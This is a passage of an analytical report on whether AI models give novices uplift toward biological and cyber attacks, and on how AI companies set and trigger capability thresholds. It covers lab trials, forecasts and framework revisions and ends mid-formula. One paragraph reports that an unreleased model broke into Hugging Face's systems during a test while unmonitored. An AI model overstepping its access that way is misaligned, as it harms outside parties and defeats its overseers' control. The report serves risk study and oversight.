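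The surveyed experts also estimated the risk, in 2028, of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. Their median estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI could match the top team on the written test. It rose only to 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make live influenza virus, even though that would be far more direct evidence of danger. The difference may just be noise in the medians, but it suggests that the experts took a high score on the written test to imply a lot of practical ability, which the test didn't measure.

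### Inside the laboratory trial

From June to August 2025, the research non-profit Active Site ran the largest public test of that practical ability. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes this randomised controlled trial of 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. All of them had four hours of training in using AI. They were then randomly assigned to two groups, with 77 allowed to use AI and the internet and 76 the internet alone.

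The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory. They received goals but no instructions, and had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic with their safety filters off. The scientists who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

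Three core tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning), and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The main measure, which the researchers registered in advance, was how many people completed all three. The table combines that result with the rates for each task in Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*

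| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Cell culture | 69% | 55% |
| Molecular cloning | 16% | 18% |
| Virus production | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA (extension) | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people in the AI group and five in the internet group completed the core tasks. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore reasonably compatible with anything from AI cutting the success rate by about three quarters to AI more than doubling it.

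The secondary results were a little better for AI. In cell culture, the AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average. Among people who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of the AI group and 63% of the internet group succeeded at this task, a statistically significant difference. But the researchers used a one-sided test, which counts only differences in AI's favor. It put the probability of seeing such a gap by chance at 2.5%, and a two-sided test would put it at about 5%. The researchers also compared several tasks, which makes it more likely that one would look promising by chance.

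Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group completed the step. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because the steps are far from independent: anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones. A statistical model that allowed for this gave a probability of 81% to 96%, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

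### What can so few successes rule out?

In the trial, four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core tasks, which fits a true rate of roughly 1% to 13%. This rules out the forecasters' median prediction of 27%.

The trial doesn't rule out the benefit that forecasters expected from AI. Their median predictions, which included a 12% success rate for the internet group, imply that AI would multiply the success rate by 2.25, and this is inside the trial's confidence interval. If 66 of 1,000 beginners succeeded at the core tasks with the internet alone, anywhere from 16 to about 170 successes with AI added would be consistent with the trial.

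The trial had little statistical power because very few participants succeeded. Its designers had assumed success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it, which was even more optimistic than the outside forecasts. Given the internet group's actual success rate of 6.6%, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would raise the rate to about 12%, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Two more successes in the AI group would have put it ahead of the internet group.

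Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks to get a more precise estimate, using a statistical model they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62. AI models from mid-2025 might therefore double the chance of success for beginners like these, but are very unlikely to multiply it by five or ten.

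Active Site notes that the chance of completing all the core tasks is the product of the chances of completing each one. Multiplying the overall rates in the table would give about 2% for the AI group and 1.2% for the internet group, much lower than the actual results. The results were higher because the same capable people tended to succeed at several tasks, and because they had to succeed at cell culture before trying virus production. Risk models that multiply average success rates may therefore underestimate how often a few talented people complete every step.

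The trial's conditions also differed from those a real attacker would face, some making the work easier and others harder, so the result is hard to apply to real attacks. Active Site supplied the laboratory and materials, and nobody had to combine the tasks into one project. But participants had only eight weeks, could not study at home, and had no reason to persist beyond their pay. In an essay published by METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, one of the trial's co-authors says it is still unknown whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

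### Superforecasters, experts and virologists

In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the trial's result. The last column is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it.

| Group | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
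| Superforecasters, median | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists, median | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| All forecasters, median | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Trial result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The biosecurity experts' medians fell between those of the other two groups. Superforecasters came closest on both success rates, and virologists did worst, perhaps because people who do this work daily forget how hard it is to learn. But the virologists expected the smallest proportional benefit from AI, and their ratio is close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated with their model for the core tasks. Their error was therefore mostly in predicting how well beginners would do, rather than how much AI would help them.

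None of the differences between the groups was statistically significant, although the ranking held in more than three-quarters of the analysts' simulated resamples. One trial can't show that generalists are better than specialists at predicting laboratory results.

The result barely changed forecasts of catastrophe. Parry and colleagues had asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion in damage. Of the 65 people who answered again after learning the result, 26 lowered their estimates, 30 did not change them and nine raised them. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people who had predicted the trial best, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

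Such small changes are reasonable, since a trial of beginners provides little evidence about laboratory accidents, trained scientists or government programmes. The changes are also far smaller than the disagreement among forecasters. In the first round, the middle half of the estimates ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold difference.

The written test's apparent lack of effect is harder to explain. Experts in the first study put the risk at 1.5% if AI matched the top virology team. The second study collected its estimates after o3 had done so, yet the median was 0.3%, the same as the first group's estimate without that condition. The two groups were different, so nobody necessarily contradicted themselves. Still, forecasts of how people would react to a test result are doubtful evidence of how much the result matters.

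### Why did the tests disagree?

Part of the forecasting error was unrelated to AI. Forecasters expected 12% of the internet group to succeed, nearly twice the actual share, so they would have overestimated the AI group's success rate even if they had expected AI to make no difference. Hong and colleagues cite research showing that forecasters also usually overestimate treatment effects in social science studies.

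Another reason is that a written test measures how well a model answers well-posed questions, while the trial measured what beginners could do with a model's help. Experts write the test questions, using the right terms and supplying the relevant details. A beginner may not know which details matter or recognize a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although interpreting images is a large part of the Virology Capabilities Test. Participants who used AI more did not do better at cell culture, so asking too few questions does not fully explain their results.

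Some skills are also easier to learn by watching. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, the AI group came to find AI less helpful, while the internet group increasingly made the same mistake as the forecasters, believing that AI would have helped them.

Arguments over this result continue an older dispute about whether hands-on skill can be written down. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) distinguish routine techniques, which beginners can learn without a teacher in weeks, from expert judgement, which takes years. They argue that defenders rely too much on inexperience as a barrier. The trial supports them on routine techniques, because about 80% of participants learned to measure liquids accurately and more than half of the internet group managed cell culture. It supports them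 less on longer procedures, because only nine of the 153 participants completed the core sequence, even with the materials supplied.

In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with colleagues at SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, reanalysed participants' conversations with AI about the cloning task and attributed many of the failures to bad advice from the models. The original coding had credited 56 people in the AI group with requesting the right materials. Only 12 of them succeeded, which suggested that the main obstacle was working by hand. But laboratory notebooks showed that only 29 had used a combination of materials and method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

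The reanalysis implies that better advice could have made a large difference. If all 60 people who requested materials had chosen correctly and then succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the cloning task, or 32% of the AI group instead of 16%. This estimate is probably too high, because the people who chose correctly may also have been more skilled at the bench. The internet group also did about as well at cloning without AI. SecureBio, which helped create the written test, has an interest in showing that knowledge matters.

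### What tests of newer models show

Later studies mostly find that AI helps more with computer work than with laboratory work. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) contrasts the Active Site trial with a study of eight sets of computer-based tasks, in which beginners with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical review of that study, points out that accuracy rose from 5% to 17%, so the beginners still got most answers wrong. The beginners with AI also did worse than the models alone, which again suggests that people have trouble using AI to its full ability.

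Smaller trials fit the same pattern, according to *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026). Anthropic found that its model Claude Opus 4 multiplied scores by 2.53 in a trial that did not involve laboratory work. Of two laboratory trials in 2025, with eight and ten people, one found no evidence of uplift and the other found an inconclusive trend in favour of AI.

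These results come from models that are now out of date. Rodriguez and colleagues at SecureBio and RAND found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled the participants, and handle badly written questions better. There seem to be no published laboratory results for those models from a trial as large as Active Site's. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published in November by the AI company Reflection, describes a small trial in which beginners wrote plans but did no laboratory work. It concludes that neither Beam nor the rival model Kimi K3 offers "material bio uplift". A small trial with one extreme result can't support such a firm conclusion, and comparing two AI models doesn't show how much either helps beyond internet access alone. Reflection has begun laboratory trials of more capable models.

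Parry and colleagues have collected forecasts for a repeat of the Active Site trial. The median forecast was that 7% of the AI group would succeed with 2026 models and 11% with 2030 models. The middle half of the 2026 forecasts ranged only from 6% to 7.5%. In a group of 77, the only result in that range is five successes, one more than in 2025. The forecasters were probably anchoring on the first result, and they had seen each other's answers. If better advice did double success at cloning, the 2026 forecast could easily be too low.

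A repeat of the Active Site trial would need to be quick to be useful. METR's essay puts the trial's cost at $1.9 million, less than one well-known biology benchmark cost, but a team of four spent over a year on it, and companies released four leading models while it was running. The essay suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that companies can run on every model.

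Newer written tests are meant to resemble laboratory work more closely. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because tests built from images selected for scientific papers may leave out the ambiguity of everyday work. Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which summarizes OpenAI's tests of a later model, describes one in which the model must predict the results of 21 unpublished experiments.

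*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave AI agents real laboratory records and asked them to choose the next experiment. The two best models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41% of the grading criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next step, although a one-sentence hint often showed that they had the relevant knowledge. A beginner would not know what hint to give. But these tests leave out the human user, so they don't measure how much of a model's ability a beginner could use.

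All the laboratory trials described here used beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* argues that people with some university training in biology might benefit more, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. METR's essay says that trials with teams of experts will be much harder to run, because experts are hard to recruit and success on a new research problem is hard to define. The laboratory trials therefore don't show how much AI would help people who already have the skills, such as the anthrax mailer of 2001.

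### Do models pass through stages?

In *Foundation models may exhibit staged progression in novel CBRN threat disclosure*, Esvelt (2025) studied whether a model could reveal a danger its user did not already know about. His example was mirror bacteria, hypothetical cells whose molecules are mirror images of normal ones. He co-authored a report on their risks and ran the study shortly before the report was published in December 2024, so the models could not have learned its conclusions in training.

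Twelve people with graduate training in biology had an hour to predict what would happen if someone released such bacteria. Ten could use Claude Sonnet 3.5 and web search, and they averaged 28.5 out of 100. The other two could use only web search and averaged 43.5. A magazine article from 2010 scored 36. But when Esvelt questioned Sonnet himself, trying not to give away the answer, its summary scored 80. A smaller model, Haiku 3.5, scored 5 even with his guidance.

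From this he proposed four stages:

1. The model can't reason correctly about the threat, even with guidance from an expert who knows about it.
2. It can do so with that expert's guidance.
3. It can reveal the threat to an expert who doesn't know about it.
4. It can reveal the threat to someone with no expertise.

Haiku was at Stage 1 and Sonnet at Stage 2. Developers could invite experts with private knowledge of a threat to test each new model, and add safeguards when a model reaches Stage 2 or 3. These stages depend on the user's skill, whereas those of a maturity taxonomy depend on whether anyone has carried out an attack.

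Esvelt warns that a model might skip stages, for example by going from Stage 1 to Stage 3 in one generation. A developer who tested each release would then never see the Stage 2 warning. He also calls the experiment a case study because it covered only one threat, and admits that his prompts may have leaked hints. The comparison group of two people was too small, and Sonnet helped grade the answers, including its own. The evidence for Stages 1 and 2 comes from a single expert questioning two models, and no model had yet reached Stage 3 or 4. The LabBench finding about hints suggests that the gap between guided and unguided models is real, but not that models close it in an orderly sequence.

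### Finding the costly steps in a cyberattack

Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a way to connect test results more closely to real attacks. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, start from the idea that AI is most dangerous when it makes an expensive part of an attack cheap. Their method has four steps:

1. Collect typical attacks. The researchers used more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with other incident data, to describe seven common types, including phishing and malware.
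2. Find the costly steps in each attack, which they call bottlenecks, using records of past break-ins and experts' estimates of time, effort and skill.
3. Design tests of whether a model can make those steps faster, more reliable or easier.
4. Run the tests and combine the results into a score for how much the model reduces the cost of an attack.

They compare this to measuring inflation with a basket of goods. Suppose an attack takes 100 days of work, 90 of which go into finding a software flaw. A model that instantly does everything else saves 10% of the work, while one that halves the search time saves 45%. A test that gave every step equal weight would rank the first model higher.

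The same reasoning helps explain the Active Site result. AI seemed to help most with cell culture, which more than half of the internet group could already do. It didn't help with cloning, which more than four-fifths of both groups failed, so progress on the easier task did little to raise the number who completed all three tasks.

In the DeepMind study, Gemini 2.0 Flash solved 11 of 50 hacking challenges, including only one of the 12 hardest. The researchers concluded that AI at the time mainly helped attackers work faster and at a larger scale, without giving them breakthrough abilities. They also found that existing tests concentrated on exploiting flaws and neglected steps such as gathering information about a target and avoiding detection.

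That conclusion fitted the espionage campaign of September 2025 but was out of date by May 2026, when Google reported the criminals' zero-day exploit. The researchers had named the search for zero-days as a demanding step that AI might make easy, so their method identified the right thing to watch. But a test of one model couldn't show when a later model would make that step practical.

The method's main weakness is that it relies on past attacks. People rarely attempt what they think is impossible, so a list of their attempts will leave out attacks that only a better model would make practical. The cost estimates are also subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. And testing each step separately can miss what happens when AI joins the steps, as it did in the espionage campaign.

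## How do frontier safety frameworks set and trigger capability thresholds?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind decide which safeguards a model needs by judging what it can do, without waiting for anyone to misuse it. They have usually acted as soon as they could no longer rule out a dangerous ability. In biology, this put safeguards in place before any known attack. In hacking, the first formal trigger came about five months after spies used a rival company's model to break into real targets.

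### What the thresholds say

The table is based on Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), as revised in July, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI's framework has two levels, High and Critical.

| Threshold | What the model can do | Evidence that counts | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain, and use, a potentially catastrophic weapon | All available evidence, with no fixed test | Filters on requests and answers, vetted access for exceptions, constant testing of the filters, protection against theft of the model |
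| Anthropic, new kinds of weapon | Replace the rare specialists that a well-funded team would need to design a weapon as harmful as COVID-19 or worse | As above | At least the same protections, covering more uses, plus advice to policymakers |
| Anthropic, cyber | No threshold | None | None set by a threshold |
| OpenAI, biology, High | Give novices meaningful help in creating known threats | Tests and expert judgement | Protection against misuse before release, and security controls |
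| OpenAI, biology, Critical | Help an expert create a highly dangerous new threat, or do all the work of making one without people | As above | Safeguards during development as well |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Remove obstacles to larger-scale hacking, for example by automating attacks on reasonably well-defended targets | As above | As for High in biology |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a general goal | As above | Safeguards during development as well |
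| Google DeepMind, biology and similar weapons | Help attackers with low to medium resources enough to add severe harm | Tests with a lower alert level that prompts closer study | Security controls, and a written case for safety before general release |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Help with high-impact cyberattacks enough to add severe harm | As above | As above |

All eight thresholds belong at the demonstration stage, because none of them requires an attacker to have used the capability. The cyber thresholds can rest on a full demonstration, since testers can safely build a working exploit on their own machines. Nobody can responsibly test the biological thresholds in full, so companies have to combine partial evidence, such as written tests and trials with harmless organisms. Their decisions on biology therefore fall somewhere between the idea and demonstration stages.

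Evidence of real misuse still affects the safeguards. Anthropic looks for ways around its filters by using intelligence about attackers and rewarding outsiders who find weaknesses. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that in October Anthropic also completed an automated system for this work, which had to match what the company's paid outside testers could find together.

The thresholds use words such as "significantly" and "meaningful", so two careful people could apply them differently to the same result. For example, the Active Site trial's margin of error is wide enough that one person could conclude the models gave significant help and another that they didn't. Anthropic admits it can't say in much detail beforehand which tests will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold.

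Frameworks also choose a baseline to compare the model with. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes OpenAI's High threshold for biology, which compares a novice who has the model with one who has the tools of 2021. Anthropic's threshold for new weapons uses as its baseline a world with only the best AI models of 2023. Because these baselines are fixed, a model can cross the threshold even if it adds nothing to what free rival models already offer.

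A baseline that moved with each release would have the opposite problem, because it could miss risk that builds up over several releases. Suppose five models in a row each raise a novice's chance of success by 20% over the one before. No single release looks alarming, but with the fifth model the novice's chance is about two and a half times what it was originally. The fixed baseline is better for deciding how dangerous a model is, but it is of little use for estimating how much harm one company can prevent by holding its model back.

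### Why fraud has no threshold

None of the three companies has a threshold for fraud, although the four stages place it among the most mature AI-enabled threats. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or irreversible, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*. Fraud does not meet the severity criterion, which OpenAI defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The AI-linked losses that the FBI recorded for 2025 would have to grow more than 200-fold to reach $200 billion.

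In April 2025, OpenAI dropped its threshold for persuasion, a capability close to fraud, because it did not fit the definition of severe harm. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this reasoning unconvincing and quoted the old Critical level, which required content persuasive enough to move "almost anyone". That level would not have covered the fraud that occurred, since a scammer with thousands of targets needs to convince only a few. Google DeepMind added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, but it also requires severe harm.

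Leaving fraud out is defensible if these frameworks are only for catastrophes. Companies can watch for scams, ban the accounts responsible and improve their filters after the first cases, but waiting for the first cases of an epidemic would be far too late. Still, leaving fraud out means a company can comply fully with its framework while scammers use its models every day.

### When companies acted

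| Date | Company and model | Threshold | Basis | First known misuse of that kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Biological weapons | Could not rule it out | None known |
| July 2025 | OpenAI, ChatGPT agent | Biology, High | Could not rule it out | None known |
| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | Cyber, High | Could not rule it out | September 2025 |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber, Critical | Could not rule it out | None known at this level |
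| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Cyber, Critical | Shown in tests | None known at this level |
| 10 November 2026 | Anthropic, future models | AI-accelerated research | Expected | Not a form of misuse |

The first trigger came when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 on 22 May 2025. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let a model keep the ordinary safeguards only if it was "sufficiently far away" from every threshold. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 had crossed the biological threshold, but it could no longer show that the model was well short of it, so the company switched on its stronger protections, known as AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3).

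OpenAI made a similar decision on 17 July 2025 for ChatGPT agent, which could browse the web and carry out tasks. The company had no definitive evidence that the model could help a novice cause severe biological harm, and called its decision precautionary. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the company had given some notice in June 2025 by outlining its preparations as its models approached the threshold.

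The Active Site trial ended the following month and found much less benefit for beginners than forecasters had expected. This result makes both biological triggers look early, but it doesn't show they were false alarms, because the companies had not predicted an attack and the trial couldn't exclude a doubling of beginners' success. The absence of a known attack doesn't show that the safeguards worked either, because such attacks were extremely rare before AI.

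Cyber safeguards came later relative to the threat. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company first treated a model as High in cybersecurity in February 2026. The model was GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, and OpenAI again acted as a precaution. But Anthropic had detected the espionage campaign run through Claude in September 2025. The comparison is a little unfair to OpenAI because the spies used another company's model. Still, OpenAI's first High rating came too late to give advance warning of such attacks.

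Google DeepMind's lower alert level for cyberattacks gave an earlier signal, in time to be useful. Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached it by June 2025, at least three months before Anthropic detected the espionage campaign. That August, another Gemini model, Deep Think, reached the alert level for biological and similar weapons. Neither alert meant that the model had crossed the threshold itself.

The cautious standard "could not rule it out" is becoming harder to apply. In February 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting difficult and required assessments "more subjective than we would like" (Anthropic, 2026). To avoid relying only on such assessments, the company had promised when it launched Opus 4.5 to write a report on sabotage risk for each later model that was clearly more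 capable. It published the Opus 4.6 report that February despite its decision about the threshold. As models improve, "could not rule it out" may come to describe nearly every new release and so stop helping people identify the more dangerous ones.

### Astra, from doubt to demonstration

OpenAI announced on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model still in development. By 1 September it had decided that Astra met the threshold. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of writing exploits for known flaws. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Astra exploited these flaws far more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and found and used two zero-days in the process.

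In expert-led tests, Astra also built an attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a file, and another that gave an ordinary account full control of a hardened operating system. These results are much stronger evidence than OpenAI had for its earlier triggers, and they count as a demonstration.

Concluding that Astra had met the threshold still took some judgement. The threshold requires the model to produce working exploits, from minor to severe, for many well-protected critical systems with no person involved. OpenAI described successes against one browser and one operating system, and did not say how much help the experts gave. Even so, waiting for proof across many systems would have been a poor reason to delay safeguards.

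OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release of the model, as GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning and two days after OpenAI confirmed the rating. OpenAI had used the time to tighten security and strengthen the safeguards, and it initially limited advanced hacking work to a small group of testers. In OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around the rules, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve, so OpenAI adds separate filters and monitors accounts.

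The thresholds did not prevent a breach that same summer, when an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that chief scientist Jakub Pachocki said OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it had underestimated the model's abilities. The model did not have a Critical rating, since Astra, a different model, was the first that OpenAI rated Critical.

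OpenAI believes that the safeguards on its released products at the time would have prevented the break-in. If so, the company had adequate safeguards but failed to apply them where they were needed. Any scheme that ties safeguards to estimated ability has this weakness, because an estimate that is too low also leaves out the safeguards that would limit the harm from that error.

Applying every safeguard to every model would avoid that problem but take more computing power. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) estimates that its new monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all evaluations and trial-and-error training that involve both tools and a model at least as capable as Sol. This is still a capability threshold, but it is lower and depends less on judging a particular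 danger.

### The Claude Mythos Preview case

Anthropic imposed its best-known restriction on a model without a capability threshold triggering it. When it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it cited a leap in hacking ability and limited access to the organisations in Project Glasswing, which included Apple, Google, Microsoft and about 40 smaller or less prominent groups that maintain important software.

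Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It was also much better than Claude Opus 4.6 at turning flaws into attacks. In a test on Firefox, Opus 4.6 produced working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

Anthropic's policy had no cyber threshold, so holding the model back for this reason was voluntary. The restriction still lasted longer than the delay under OpenAI's written threshold. Nine weeks passed before Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use on 9 June. Its safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, so legitimate users whose requests looked suspicious could still get an answer, though perhaps a worse one.

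In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence and found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the previous trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. The number of flaws found can't settle that question, because it depends on how much time and money people spend searching and whether anyone had searched the same places before. An older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws.

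If Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of the earlier trend, a similar model would otherwise have arrived in about November 2026. Fable 5 reached the public in June, about five months before that. The restriction therefore gave defenders a short head start, and after June protection had to come mainly from the safeguards.

The review also gives stronger support for the restriction than for the benefits of Project Glasswing. The programme was meant to help defenders find flaws first, but the model improved more clearly at exploiting them, which matters more to attackers. Working exploits do help defenders see which flaws are urgent. But if the model was only slightly better at finding flaws, the defenders' advantage may have come mostly from the money and attention that Glasswing brought.

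Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview also came too late to warn of first use, because the espionage campaign was already about seven months old. Restricting one leading model can't stop attackers from using others. In May, while Mythos Preview was still restricted, Google reported the criminals' zero-day exploit, which was apparently built with help from an unnamed AI model.

### Acting on a forecast

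In November 2026, Anthropic announced that it had met a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, and it based this on models that did not yet exist. Such AI worries Anthropic partly because all the other threats could then develop very quickly. To meet the threshold, a company must either have models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or "observe or expect" progress at double the normal rate, plausibly due in large part to automation.

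Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of normal progress in one. Anthropic's example is a normal year in which more computing power and better methods each bring a threefold gain, or ninefold together. At double the rate, the year's gain would be 81-fold rather than 18-fold, because the two years' gains multiply. The baseline must be the fastest progress sustained over at least three generations of models without much help from AI.

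*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces how Anthropic's position changed across three filings for its planned share sale. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a major acceleration until afterwards. On 2 November it added that this had already happened. On 10 November it said it had met the threshold based on what it expected, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". A day earlier, it had judged that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it called that assessment uncertain.

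Relying on expectations makes sense here because the usual measurements, a new model's scores, show faster progress only after the research behind that model is finished. Anthropic's August risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR, which saw the full version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, though most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Measurements this rough can't distinguish 1.97 from 2, so the outcome of a rule that required an observed doubling would have depended on measurement error.

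Newer evidence was consistent with this. AP (2026) reported on 5 November that an independent group had found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. But the finding covers the company's overall pace, and more staff and computing power could also have contributed to the increase.

However, outsiders can't check a forecast the way they can test a model. METR said that Anthropic's redactions kept it from sharing the company's forecasts for future models. Anthropic said the redacted material could help competitors move faster. Zinner points out that the filing also doesn't specify which models Anthropic has in mind, how much acceleration it expects, or when, so nobody will be able to score this forecast as they can the NCSC's.

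The practical effect is also unclear. At this threshold, Anthropic plans to log all critical AI development and have AI search the logs for signs of trouble, run ambitious security projects, and test its models' behaviour more thoroughly. It has not promised to pause, and after announcing that it had met the threshold, it said it was still "evaluating the implications".

### Why companies rewrote their thresholds

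Frameworks have changed most in what happens when a company reaches a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that in its first policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic committed to pausing if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. The February 2026 rewrite separated the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" on its own. Anthropic argues that if careful companies paused while others continued, the least careful would set the pace of development.

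Anthropic still commits to delaying its most advanced models in some circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead or when all its serious competitors have strong safeguards that it does not yet match. The argument about competitors is reasonable, but the change makes the policy less predictable because a model crossing a threshold no longer determines by itself what Anthropic will do.

Other revisions changed the thresholds or the way companies test for them.

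| Date | Change | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic turned its threshold for AI that can copy itself and adapt into a prompt for further tests | The ability, at the level first set, did not require stronger safeguards |
| October 2024 | Anthropic dropped fixed tests and a required sixfold safety margin | Tests go out of date, and the science could not support a precise margin |
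| March 2025 | Anthropic added a threshold for helping moderately resourced state weapons programmes | To clarify which abilities need more than ASL-3 |
| April 2025 | OpenAI dropped persuasion | It did not fit the definition of severe harm |
| May 2026 | Anthropic revised its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons | To match the threat more closely |
| July 2026 | Anthropic ruled that AI-assisted research does not meet its threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to catch the start of runaway self-improvement |

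Most of these reasons are plausible, and some correct real mistakes. The loss of the sixfold margin is more worrying, because the margin was meant to give warning while a model was still well short of danger. Anthropic admitted in 2024 that its evaluations in one area were not designed to establish that margin and that its methods could not predict it with confidence. A margin that can't be measured gives little protection, but removing it also removed a formal source of early warning.

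Companies may loosen their safety rules as their models approach the thresholds that trigger them. The best evidence is that on 14 May 2025, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, Anthropic excluded all sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who wanted to steal the model, from the attackers that its ASL-3 security had to withstand. Anthropic argued that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated its filters than through theft. The argument is fair, but changing the rule just before it took effect was bad for trust.

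Anthropic revised the definition of its AI research threshold in April and July 2026. The July change made the threshold harder to meet, but the company still announced in November that it had met it. This is evidence against the suspicion that developers raise thresholds to avoid meeting them. Anthropic concedes that this threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". Such frequent revision makes any long-run record hard to score, since a model that met the definition in May might not have met the one in August.

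In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it would extend its framework to cover training as well as release, because models had become risky to develop and test even internally. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published on 18 November, organises safeguards by stage, with isolation during research, close monitoring during internal use, and protection against misuse after release. This approach would have suited the Hugging Face case better, since the model caused the damage before anyone had decided whether to release it.

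## What does the forecasting record imply for where thresholds should sit?

A threshold should sit early when the first attack could be catastrophic, but it can sit later when losses build up gradually and a company still has time to respond. Forecasts of misuse have often been wrong, but a company needs only a rough idea of how likely the misuse is, how much a safeguard would help, and how quickly it could put that safeguard in place to choose a threshold.

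### When do safeguards pay?

Safeguards are worth their cost when

*p* × *L* × *s* > *C*

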